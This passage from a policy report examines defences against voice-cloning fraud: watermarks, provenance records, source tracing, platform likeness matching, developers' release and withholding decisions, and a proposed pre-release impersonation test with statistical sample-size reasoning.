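A watermark detector normally recognises only the watermark it was built for. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a general detector by training it on six watermarking schemes. Its AUC was 0.88 on recordings similar to its training data, but about 0.63 on two test sets that used three unfamiliar schemes and new languages or accents. At a threshold fixed beforehand, it detected 9% of the watermarked recordings in one set and 31% in the other. Anyone checking a suspicious recording therefore needs the right detector for each company's watermark.

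Large developers have reduced this problem by adopting the same technology, Google DeepMind's SynthID. Google had used it on 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to PPC Land. ElevenLabs began adding it to speech generated by free users in June 2026. The company's *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* lists July as the month for extending it to every subscription and audio product. OpenAI began adding it to supported audio from ChatGPT and its developer interface on 31 July, according to the company's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

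Checking tools are still partly divided by company. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a public checker that covers output from Google and partners including OpenAI, while ElevenLabs and OpenAI each offer a tool for their own output.

There is little published evidence on how well SynthID works in audio. Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that the mark survives trimming, compression and changes of speed, and that ElevenLabs' own tests showed a high detection rate with few false alarms. He gives no figures, and Google DeepMind's page has none for audio either. All the detailed error rates given above come from research schemes, so it is hard to say how often a SynthID mark in a cloned voice would survive a phone call.

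A positive result identifies only the company whose tool made the recording, so an authorised audiobook and a fraudulent message can carry the same mark. Fletcher says that ElevenLabs can also trace a recording to the user who generated it, which would be more useful to an investigator. A negative result does not rule out AI generation. OpenAI's checker reports no conclusion when it finds no mark, and ElevenLabs speech from before June 2026 has no SynthID mark.

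### Open weights and the duty to mark

AudioSeal watermarks speech in a separate step after a model generates it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watermark everything it sends out. If the company releases the weights, whoever downloads them controls the surrounding software and can skip this step. Watermarking during generation has the same weakness when the software that applies the mark runs on the user's computer. Small models such as ZONOS3-Mini already run on a phone, so a fraudster doesn't need a service that watermarks its output.

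The law in the European Union places the duty on providers. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires them to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, sets out the dates:

- Systems placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 have had to comply since that day.
- Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement confirms that the second date comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that gave older systems extra time. The duty now covers both groups. To comply, OpenAI extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026.

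China's labelling rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require providers to put a hidden label in a generated file's metadata, and services that imitate voices must generally add an audible notice as well. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. An audible notice could warn a listener directly, whereas a machine-readable mark helps only if someone uses software to check for it. But neither law gives a fraudster with a downloaded model much reason to label the result.

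### Signed provenance records

A provenance record is information attached to a file about where the file came from and how it was made or edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The signing software computes a short fingerprint of the content, adds it to the record, and signs the record with a secret key. A checker recomputes the fingerprint and uses the matching public key to confirm that nothing has changed since signing.

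A provenance record can hold much more information than a watermark. A valid signature on the record is strong evidence of who signed it, but it doesn't show that the contents are true or that the person whose voice appears in them consented.

A provenance record is also easy to lose. OpenAI notes that uploading, downloading or converting a file can strip or break it. Since most genuine recordings have never had one, a missing record is not evidence that a recording is fake. ElevenLabs uses both watermarks and provenance records, and Fletcher hopes the watermark could eventually help reattach a lost record.

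A phone call has no file to attach a provenance record to. If the victim records the call, their phone creates a new file with no link to the original audio. A signed record could help a newspaper that receives a suspicious clip of a politician, but it would not have helped Molesini when the supposed lawyer called.

### Tracing a recording to the system that made it

If a fake recording has no readable watermark or provenance record, investigators can try to identify the system that made it, which is called source tracing. The software relies on small differences between the sounds that different generators produce.

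Source tracing can be very accurate for generators it already knows. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) reports that its method identified the correct one 99.76% of the time on MLAAD, a public collection of generated speech in many languages. Recognising that a recording comes from an unknown generator is harder. With the threshold set to accept 95% of recordings from known generators, the method wrongly accepted 2.04% of recordings from unseen generators as known.

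If police had 1,000 fakes, half from known systems and half from new ones, then at those rates the software would attribute about ten fakes from new systems to a system that hadn't made them, and would label 25 from known systems as unknown. That would be useful in an investigation, but the figures come from a research collection. Detectors lose accuracy when recordings have passed through phones and social media, and source tracing probably does too.

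Detecting that a recording came from an unknown system doesn't identify the system. Methods that choose from a fixed list of generators fail on new ones, according to *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes* (2025). *Audio Deepfake Verification* (2025) proposes comparing two recordings instead, much as speaker verification does, to decide whether the same system made both. Police could then link a series of scam calls before anyone knew which tool the callers had used.

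Investigators who identify the system that generated a fake must still find the person who used it. A commercial service may have account records that could help, but thousands of people may have downloaded an open model.

### Matching faces and voices on platforms

Platforms can search uploads for a person's likeness instead of for signs of the tool that made a fake. YouTube's likeness detection compares new uploads with the faces of people who have enrolled, so it doesn't need the fake to carry a watermark or provenance record.

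Only adults who own or manage a YouTube channel can enrol. According to YouTube's help page, they must consent to biometric matching and provide a government-issued identity document and a short video of their face. Verification can take five days. YouTube then builds a template of the face from that video and the person's own uploads. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), the software scans each new video once and doesn't search older ones. Anyone who enrols after a fake appears will therefore have to find and report it by hand.

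Matches go into a list for the enrolled person to review. That person can leave the video up, file a copyright request if it reuses their own footage, or ask for its removal on privacy grounds. YouTube doesn't grant every privacy request, and it considers whether the video is parody or satire. Since August 2026, the person can also make a likeness claim, which Rijo says can block a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on any of four grounds:

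- The person gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody or satire, or serves the public interest.
- Nobody altered the content or made it with AI.
- The claimed content doesn't appear in the video.

Voice matching is newer, and YouTube had only announced it when Macdonald reported on it in September 2026. According to Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, YouTube planned to start matching speaking voices later that year. According to the help page, YouTube will use audio from a creator's own videos and may later ask for a voice sample. If YouTube uses speaking voices only to support face matches, a cloned voice over unrelated pictures could still go undetected.

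Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, announced on 4 December that YouTube was starting to offer artists who opt in a separate tool that finds matches to their singing voices. They can ask YouTube to remove a match or leave it up, but Flynn (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*, notes that they can't yet earn money from it. TikTok was testing its own likeness tool in July, according to Priyadarshini (2026), in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*.

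YouTube concedes its face matching can miss fakes and list genuine footage, but its help page gives no error rates. The tool suits performers and politicians, whose imitators want an audience. It can't help when a fraudster clones someone's voice and uses it only in private calls.

### Marks during a live call

A watermark can warn a victim only if the fraudster's software adds it, the phone line preserves it, and the victim's phone runs the matching detector. Preserving it is difficult because calls routinely pass through codecs and noise-removal software, as *CRAW* (2026) points out.

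*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a research system for smartphone calls. In clean conditions, the system found 93% of marks at a 1% false alarm rate, and added noise made little difference. Its AUC fell to 0.76 and 0.54 under two harsher kinds of filtering, and heavy compression also weakened the mark.

*CallShield* (2026) uses a live watermark to authenticate the caller. This is a more promising idea, because it doesn't rely on the fraudster to mark anything. A bank could mark all its calls and tell customers to distrust any call without the mark. The system hides a 16-bit message in the speech, and in simulated tests it read most individual bits correctly but often failed to recover the whole message. The arithmetic shows why. If each bit had a 98% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all 16 would be right only 72% of the time:

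0.98^16 = 0.72

At that success rate, a bank's customers would learn to hang up on more than a quarter of its genuine calls, unless the system could repeat the message or correct errors.

For now, these tools help mainly after an impersonation has happened. If someone had recorded the call in the Fideuram case, a readable mark might have led investigators to the service that cloned the lawyer's voice, and perhaps to the customer. It would not have helped Molesini decide about the transfer during the call.

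## What developers have released, restricted and withheld

Consent checks and watermarks only matter once people can use a model, and its developer decides whether they can. Since 2023, some developers of voice-cloning models have kept their models to themselves, some have given access to selected customers, and others have published weights that anyone can download.

In this table, a likeness score is an average similarity score or a listener rating. None of the developers published an acceptance rate for listeners or verification software.

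| System | Decision | Likeness scores from the developer? | Warning about misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | Withheld, January 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Voicebox (Meta) | Withheld, June 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Preview for selected partners, March 2024 | No | Yes |
| VibeVoice (Microsoft) | Open weights, August 2025; partly withdrawn in September | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-TTS (Alibaba) | Open weights, January 2026 | Yes | No |
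| Dessa (Block) | Research preview, October 2026 | No | Only in general terms |
| ZONOS3-Mini (Zyphra) | Open weights, November 2026 | Yes | No |

### Two models kept back in 2023

Microsoft's researchers described VALL-E in January 2023 and posted sample recordings, but not the model. They warned that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. In their tests, listeners rated its copies of voices 4.38 out of 5 for similarity to the speaker, compared with 4.5 for real recordings and 3.45 for YourTTS, a leading open system at the time. The researchers didn't say how close a copy would have to be before Microsoft withheld a model. In 2024, Microsoft said it had no plans to offer the successor, VALL-E 2, to the public.

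In June 2023, Meta said it would not release the Voicebox model or its code because of the risk of misuse. It reported an average similarity of 0.681 for Voicebox, compared with 0.580 for VALL-E. It also reported that a classifier could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech, but the classifier's results did not measure how many people the output would fool.

Neither decision kept voice cloning from the public for long. ElevenLabs opened its cloning service the same month Microsoft described VALL-E. Within weeks, people were using it to fake recordings of celebrities saying things they had never said, and the company limited cloning to paying customers. Independent programmers rebuilt Microsoft's method from its papers. By August 2023, one of them had published trained weights for a version of VALL-E X, a multilingual extension of VALL-E.

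### Voice Engine's slow expansion

OpenAI had a working version of Voice Engine in late 2022 but did not preview its custom voices until March 2024. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that copying people's voices carries serious risks, especially in an election year. The company said it would decide about a wider release after small tests and public discussion. It gave no likeness scores and did not say what result would make a wider release acceptable. A second account in June 2024 mentions internal tests on public and private voice samples but gives no results.

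Critics questioned the value of the preview. GZERO Media published the objection that nobody needed a limited test to understand the risks, since criminals were already imitating people's children to ask for money. Fortune's *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024), an Associated Press report, noted that several start-ups already sold voice cloning. The preview did produce evidence of benefits, including a case in which doctors used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video she had recorded for a school project.

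In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced that OpenAI was widening access to its Custom Voices product, though still only to eligible customers. Salama also says the new models reproduce the original sample more faithfully, but gives no figure. In September 2026, OpenAI added custom voices to a model that can hold a live conversation (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

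OpenAI lets each approved organisation create up to 20 voices from recordings, according to its developer documentation. The speaker must record a consent statement in a voice that matches the sample. The documentation doesn't name Voice Engine, so the underlying model may have changed. It also doesn't mention a list of blocked voices, which OpenAI said in 2024 should accompany any broad release. Any developer using OpenAI's interface can create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI tells them not to request a named person's voice.

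OpenAI has offered increasingly faithful copies to more customers over two and a half years. Its reasons may be sound, since approved customers are easier to supervise than the general public. But it has not published a measurement that would let outsiders check whether the risk fell or the company became more willing to accept it.

### VibeVoice and the limits of a withdrawal

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a model for podcasts that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. The release included a warning about impersonation and fraud. On 5 September, Microsoft announced that people had used the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

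Microsoft (2025) first said that it had disabled the whole VibeVoice repository until it was confident that misuse was "no longer possible". Its current notice, in *VibeVoice* (2025), says only that the company removed the text-to-speech code. *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of the model's documentation on another site, gives "widespread misuse" as the reason. Microsoft has not said what people did or how many did it, so the public cannot tell how much of the misuse involved impersonation.

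The withdrawal did not remove the model from circulation, because users had put up a backup copy by 4 September, the day before the announcement. Microsoft disabled the weights of the larger version but still links to those of the smaller one. Clark and colleagues included the larger version in their comparison in November 2026, 14 months after its withdrawal. Its average similarity was 76.1 on their 100-point scale, slightly above the average for genuine second recordings.

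Removing the official copy may have deterred some casual users, who then had to look for another one, but no one seems to have measured this effect. In December 2025, Microsoft released a smaller VibeVoice model for live speech with a set of voices that the company supplies. Microsoft had apparently concluded that limiting the choice of voices before a release was safer than withdrawing a model afterwards.

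In July 2025, the French laboratory Kyutai published the weights of a speech model but withheld the part that turns a recording into a speaker embedding, supplying a collection of ready-made voices instead. This lets developers run the model themselves without giving them an easy way to copy a chosen person's voice.

### Open weights without a risk assessment

Alibaba and Zyphra released the weights of models that users can run to clone a voice. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* announces the release of Alibaba's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows people to modify the model and use it commercially. Alibaba's stated aim is to support research and development by the community. Zyphra also published the training code for its model, ZONOS3-Mini.

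Both companies carefully measured likeness and presented it as a selling point. In each of ten languages, the best version of Qwen3-TTS had a higher average similarity score than the commercial systems MiniMax-Speech and ElevenLabs Multilingual v2. In English, Qwen3-TTS scored 0.83, MiniMax-Speech 0.76 and ElevenLabs 0.61. Neither company's report discusses misuse or whether such close copying should affect the decision to release.

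Zyphra's scores need some caution because Clark and colleagues tested the model with the same encoder they had used to reward it for higher similarity in the final stage of training. The average score rose from 79.8 to 81.2 during that stage, so the reward can't account for most of the result, but testing with a different encoder would have been fairer.

Outsiders have provided better evidence of whether these models can pass for a person. But Baroudi and colleagues ran their listening test of Qwen3-TTS after the model's release, too late for the results to affect the decision to release it.

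Developers have also continued to compete on general quality. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports that a later model in the Qwen family ranked first in a blind listening comparison in July 2026, though its lead was within the margin of error. The comparison measured listeners' preferences among the companies' stock voices, so it did not test how well each model can imitate a real person.

### Dessa

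Dessa, a model from Jack Dorsey's payments company Block, holds spoken conversations and can laugh or interrupt while the other person is talking. According to Block's *Dessa*, the company trained the model only on recorded human conversation. The News International's *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) described it as a research preview. Block has published recordings and has offered early access to a small group of AI safety researchers, asking them to find risks it has not anticipated.

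Two members of the team had faced a similar decision before. They were behind a convincing imitation of the podcaster Joe Rogan, published in 2019 by the Toronto start-up from which the group takes its name. The start-up withheld the model because it could be misused.

Block reports no measurements of Dessa's ability to impersonate people and doesn't say whether the model can copy a chosen voice. The company says Dessa picks its own voice during a conversation. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, argues that speech as natural as Dessa's will help scammers because it removes an easy sign that the caller is a machine. He also notes that Block picked the demonstrations itself. His concern is realism, but a test of impersonation would also have to establish whether users can make the model sound like a particular person. If Block releases the weights,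 it will have little control over whether users do this, since Dessa can already run on a high-end laptop.

### Whether a safety framework can stop a release

Several large developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and say what the company will do if a model reaches a certain level. A framework can require a company to delay a release until it has strong enough safeguards. The 2025 editions from five companies covered these risks:

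| Company | Framework | Main capabilities covered | Closest to impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | None |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research | Harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Weapons of mass destruction, AI research | None |
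| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Large-scale fraud and scams |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | None |

None of these editions treated impersonation as a separate risk that could hold back a release. Google DeepMind's category of harmful manipulation covers a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A cloned voice could add to that power, but a model could copy a voice perfectly and still be poor at persuading people. Meta's framework comes closest because it counts widespread economic damage from scams among the outcomes that could stop a release, but the test is the amount of damage, not how closely a copy resembles the target.

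The companies instead dealt with impersonation mainly through usage policies, which prohibit deceptively posing as someone else. These policies let a company close a user's account, but they don't require anyone to test the model first, and they are hard to enforce against someone running downloaded weights. Companies revise their frameworks, so later editions may differ. OpenAI, for example, removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025.

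Companies have a reasonable case for leaving impersonation out of their frameworks. The frameworks mainly cover catastrophes, and even the Fideuram fraud was small by that standard. They also apply mostly to a company's most capable general models, whereas a speech model small enough to run on a phone can clone a voice. But Meta's inclusion of scams suggests that many smaller losses can add up to a risk that warrants a formal threshold. Without one, a company can still withhold a voice model, as OpenAI did in 2024, but outsiders have no rule for judging that decision or a later reversal.

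### Does withholding a model prevent fraud?

The main argument against withholding a model is that it deprives honest users of a useful tool while fraudsters use another one. This argument has become much stronger since 2023. VALL-E was well ahead of YourTTS when Microsoft withheld it. By November 2026, the open ZONOS3-Mini averaged 77.5 for similarity in Zyphra's tests on noisy recordings in four languages, against 76.4 for the commercial service Cartesia Sonic 3.6. Two other open models, VoxCPM2 and OmniVoice, had higher overall averages than ZONOS3-Mini when they also received a transcript of the reference audio.

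Refusing voice cloning to everyone harms people with legitimate needs. A patient who has lost her speech may have no good substitute for a clone of her own voice, and may be unable to install and run an open model. A fraudster has more reason to make that effort, so refusing everyone could exclude more honest users than criminals.

Supporters of withholding reply that a hosted service makes fraud easier even when open models are equally good. The robocalls that imitated President Biden before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024 support this. The recording was made by a magician with no particular technical expertise, who told reporters it took him less than 20 minutes on ElevenLabs. He might not have managed it with the open software of the time. Hosted services' advantage in ease of use is shrinking, though, now that ZONOS3-Mini can run in a web browser.

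A hosted service can also cut off abusers. ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the Biden recording, but only after the calls had reached thousands of voters. Suspending an account prevents harm only if the service notices abuse early or the same person would have continued. In the Consumer Reports audit, researchers easily cloned a voice on four of six services, which suggests that companies have often made little use of the control they have.

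The strongest argument for caution is that a developer cannot take back published weights. Even Microsoft could not remove VibeVoice from circulation after the model had been public for less than two weeks. A company that starts with a restricted service, by contrast, can open it up later, as OpenAI has done. Being unable to withdraw a model matters most when it is clearly better than the open alternatives, because otherwise its release adds less to what fraudsters can already do.

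How many frauds a refusal prevents depends on two numbers:

share of frauds prevented = share that would use this model × share of those fraudsters who would not switch to another tool

If 60% of voice-cloning frauds would use a particular model, and the fraudster would switch to another tool in 80% of those cases, withholding the model would prevent 12% of the frauds (0.60 × 0.20). If only 10% would use it and the fraudster would switch in 95% of those cases, withholding it would prevent 0.5%. These figures are invented because nobody has published real ones. The FBI's annual report does not record which tools criminals used, so neither supporters nor opponents of withholding models can show how much fraud it has prevented.

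On the available evidence, it is hard to justify withholding a model from everybody when equally good open models exist. A restricted service seems a better choice for an unsure developer, because it serves some of the people who need the model and still allows a wider release later. The case for publishing weights depends on how the model compares with existing open models. Neither Alibaba nor Zyphra made that comparison to measure risk, although both had much of the data for it.

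### Laws for users and for tool makers

Most of the relevant laws apply to people who use or spread a copied voice, and only some also reach the companies that make the tools. They differ in legal force as well:

| Measure | Status | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US ruling on robocalls | In force since February 2024 | Callers |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | People who use a voice without permission, and some tool makers |
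| US NO FAKES bill | Not law | People who publish replicas, online platforms and some tool makers |
| Denmark's likeness right | Passed | Mainly people who publish imitations |
| UK voice-rights campaign | A petition and an open letter | Nobody yet |

The US Federal Communications Commission issued its ruling after the New Hampshire calls. Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* says that the ruling made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. The ruling restricts how people make calls and places no duty on the developer of the voice model.

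Tennessee's law goes further by protecting a person's voice, including imitations of it. It also lets people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission. A program built to imitate one singer could fall under this rule. A general cloning model is a harder case because it copies whatever recording the user supplies and has many lawful uses, so its developer could argue that unauthorised copying isn't its primary purpose.

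The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States. The version its sponsors reintroduced in Congress in April 2025 would make companies liable for products designed primarily to create unauthorised replicas of particular people, so it probably wouldn't cover most general models either. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Denmark has given people rights over their own face, body and voice, including the right to demand the removal of an unauthorised imitation and seek compensation, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The Danish government's 2025 proposal applied when someone made an imitation available to the public. That would help an actor whose copied voice appears in an advertisement. It fits a private scam call less well, although fraud is already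 a crime.

In August 2026, more than 80 performers, including Hugh Bonneville and Nicola Coughlan, backed the UK campaign Save Our Voices and asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to make a person's voice a legally protected right. The campaigners object both to fraudsters and to AI companies that profit from cloned voices. Their request has no legal force and leaves open what toolmakers would have to do. They also cite research in which 28% of UK adults believed that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them. This figure measures public concern, since people often can't tell whether a caller's voice was cloned.

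Other laws may influence where a developer offers cloning. In June, Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduced documentation from Elon Musk's company xAI showing that its custom voices were available only in the United States, excluding Illinois. The company gives no reason for excluding Illinois, but the state's biometric privacy law covers voiceprints and lets individuals sue companies that collect them without written consent. xAI also allows only enterprise customers to create voices through its programming interface.

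## A test before release and the rule that follows from it

None of these laws requires a developer to measure how well a model copies people before releasing it. Most guidance on synthetic media from official and expert bodies covers labels, detection and consent. The guidance includes useful parts of a release test, but no complete test of how well a model can impersonate people.

### What official and expert bodies propose

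In *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that cloned voices can fool biometric software and people. The report's chapter on testing covers watermarks, provenance records and detectors. Its advice on detectors is good. NIST wants testers to include fakes from generators that were not used to train the detector, and describes measuring the share of fakes a detector catches when its false alarm rate is held below a low limit, such as 0.01%. The report also lists synthetic voices in live phone calls among the subjects that need more research.

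NIST says much less about testing the generators. Its section on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, covers only child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The developer of a speech model could follow all of this advice and still not know how many people the model can imitate.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, media organisations and campaigners, puts more weight on consent. Its voluntary framework, *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023), lists impersonating someone to gain information or privileges among the harms to prevent. The Partnership asks toolmakers to be open about risks, publish a usage policy, and make their output as detectable as possible "without stifling innovation in photorealism". The framework doesn't define how detectable that is or set a limit on likeness.

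Organisations that join the Partnership contribute a case study each year, but the Partnership doesn't audit them. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* describes some of the results, including a dating app's improved checks on profiles. Such accounts can help other companies, but they don't replace a common measurement.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote for governments, summarises research and makes no specific policy recommendations (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025, updated 2026). The law news site JD Supra, in its article *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quotes the experts' conclusion that evidence on how well most risk management measures work in practice "remains limited". That is a good reason to count a safeguard's failures before relying on it.

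The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a release rule. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign agree to define measurable levels of risk in advance, allow a safety margin, and restrict or withdraw a model if its risk is unacceptable.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Impersonation is not on the list, though it could count as manipulation when someone uses it to deceive "high-stakes decision-makers". Signatories must also look for other risks, but the chapter does not require them to measure how closely a model can copy a person.

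The chapter also applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. ZONOS3-Mini, which can clone a voice on a phone, was trained on 112 H100 chips for about two and a half days, or 216,000 seconds. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so even at full speed the total would have been about

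112 × 216,000 × 10^15 = 2.4 × 10^22

That is about 1/400 of the threshold, so a model can be very good at copying voices and still fall far outside the rules for advanced models.

*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) classifies the risks of synthetic voices and separates, for example, fooling a biometric check from posing as an executive to get around a company's controls. This can help a tester decide what to test, but it doesn't measure how well a given model could do either. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (2026) proposes training a model so that it can no longer copy certain people's voices. The researchers concede that methods for evaluating this are underdeveloped.

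Other proposals would put legal pressure on companies. In its July complaint against Speechify, the Consumer Federation of America argues that offering cloning without meaningful safeguards is an unfair and deceptive practice. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the NO FAKES bill on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill could make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). Neither the complaint nor the bill specifies how often a safeguard may fail or how convincing a copy has to be before a model needs one.

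### Whom the copy has to fool, and from how much audio

A developer could build a release test from these proposals and from measures that researchers already use. The five-step test below combines them. None of the bodies above has proposed it, and its cut-offs are only examples.

The first step is to name whom the copy has to fool, because that determines what counts as a pass. For a scam call to a relative, the judges should be people who know the target and hear the copies over a phone line. They should also hear real recordings of the target, since listeners sometimes reject those too. For a bank, the copy has to get past both speaker verification and a detector.

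If the test relies on software, the software's threshold should be set from real recordings and stay fixed. *MUTE* (2026), a study of a method for protecting recordings against misuse, used one verification model and one threshold for all the speech generators in its cloning test. This prevents testers from choosing settings that favor a particular generator. Sun and colleagues still regard listening tests as the gold standard and recommend combining them with software measures.

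The second step is to find the shortest reference audio at which a chosen share of copies passes. Suppose that a developer chooses half, tests four lengths, and gets these invented results:

| Reference audio | Copies that pass, all targets | Copies that pass, most easily copied accent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 38% | 54% |
| 10 seconds | 66% | 79% |
| 30 seconds | 85% | 93% |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 93% |

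The minimum is 10 seconds for the whole group but 3 seconds for people with one accent. A developer who reported only the overall figure would understate the risk to people with that accent. The full table is also worth publishing, because some models get worse with very long recordings and a single minimum would not show this. The developer could vary the number of photographs or seconds of video when testing faces, and the number of words when testing writing.

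The targets should vary in age, accent and language, and all of them must agree to be copied, even if their speech is already in a public dataset. *HEAR Who Said What* (2026) points out that a dataset's licence does not amount to consent to voice cloning. The researchers had no such consent from the speakers, so they restricted the synthetic recordings to approved, non-commercial research.

Recruiting consenting speakers is practical even for a small project. *BanglaBox* (2026) adapted a speech model to Bangla using recordings from people who gave written consent and were paid more than the local market rate. Another 24 people, paid $15 an hour, judged the results. A release test would need more speakers than most research projects do, and a consent form that states exactly how the voice copies will be used.

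The tester also has to measure the model's full ability to impersonate. The EU code requires evaluators to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, since a clumsy attempt makes it look safer than it is. A tester can also weaken the attempt by accident. Kato used one cloning program that needs a transcript of the reference audio, and he discloses that he had software write the transcripts and didn't check them. Mistakes in the transcripts may have made the cloned voices less convincing. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the test should include fine-tuned versions of the model, because users will be able to make them.

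### Open models, phone lines and safeguards

In the third step, the developer runs the same test on the best model whose weights are already public. Testing two or three public models is safer, since the one with the highest similarity score may not fool the most listeners. All the models should copy the same targets from the same recordings, so that an easily copied voice doesn't favour one of them.

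The EU code already makes such a comparison. It exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, because stealing the weaker model would give a thief little. For voice cloning, the comparison shows how much a release would add to what fraudsters can already do.

The fourth step measures how often detectors miss the copies after a phone line has compressed them. The tester should put real recordings through the same line, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising the compression. The tester should also fix each detector's threshold beforehand, at an acceptable false alarm rate. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) is a useful model because it scored detectors separately on untouched fakes, on compressed and resampled ones, and on fakes altered to avoid detection. A single average would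 hide how well detectors handle compressed fakes, which matters most for phone calls.

The developer of a new model should report how well existing detectors identify its output, both before and after the detectors' makers train them on samples from the model. A large difference would be a reason to share samples before release, so that the makers can retrain their detectors before the public is exposed to the model's output.

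The last step is to test the whole service with its safeguards on. Testers try to obtain copies of consenting volunteers without completing the consent process honestly, and count how many usable recordings they get. They should test the safeguards together as well as one at a time, because two checks may fail on the same attempts. They also need to count how many honest customers the service refuses. The developer can publish the failure rates while keeping the methods private.

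If a model's weights will be released openly, the tester should count only safeguards that still work when the user controls the software. A consent page on the developer's website doesn't qualify. Removing particular voices from the model might, but the researchers who propose this found that voices in the training data were harder to suppress than voices outside it. Testing only on voices outside the training data could therefore overstate how well the removal works.

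Developers have an interest in passing their own test. The EU code generally requires outside evaluators as well as internal ones, and suggests that at least 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. A listening test with several hundred targets might take longer, mainly because of recruitment.

### How many trials are enough

A safeguard that never fails in testing may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

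(1 − *p*)^*n*

A safeguard that fails in 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing a 300-trial test without a failure. A test of 300 trials with no failures therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%.

| Independent trials with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

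Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answers. The rule applies to detectors too. To show that a detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 real recordings, and the detector must not flag any of them.

The trials have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong. The cloning test in *MUTE* used 250 samples, made from 50 audio clips with five texts each, which is a reasonable way to compare speech generators. But if a release test used the same design, and an easily copied clip tended to produce a successful impersonation with all five texts, the 250 samples would provide little more information than 50 would. Finding no successful impersonations would then rule out only success rates above about 5.8%, instead of the 1.2% that 250 independent trials would support.

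It is therefore better to copy 300 people once than 30 people ten times. If 85% of the copies pass, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points for all 300 targets, but about 10 points for a group of 50 within them. A developer who wants to make claims about six accents must test several hundred people for each accent or accept less precise results.

### From failure rates to successful impersonations

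Percentages can make a large service look safer than it is. Suppose that a service receives 50,000 unauthorised attempts at cloning a month. Its consent check stops 98% of them, and the copies that get through pass with listeners 85% of the time. The number of successful impersonations is

50,000 × 0.02 × 0.85 = 850

A success here means that a listener accepts the voice. Whether the listener then sends money also depends on the story and on what the listener does to check it.

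By this calculation, improving the check would help most. If it stopped 99% of attempts, the number would fall by half, to 425. Making the copies less convincing, so that 75% passed instead of 85%, would reduce the number only to 750 and would also spoil the product for honest customers.

The total of 850 looks more exact than it is. If the 98% came from a test with six failures in 300 trials, the true failure rate could be from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The monthly total could then be as low as 300 or as high as 1,800, even if the other two figures were exactly right. A cautious developer would plan for the higher number.

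People who fail a check can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the example shows why a service should limit repeated attempts and testers should measure success per person as well as per attempt.

### Four levels of access

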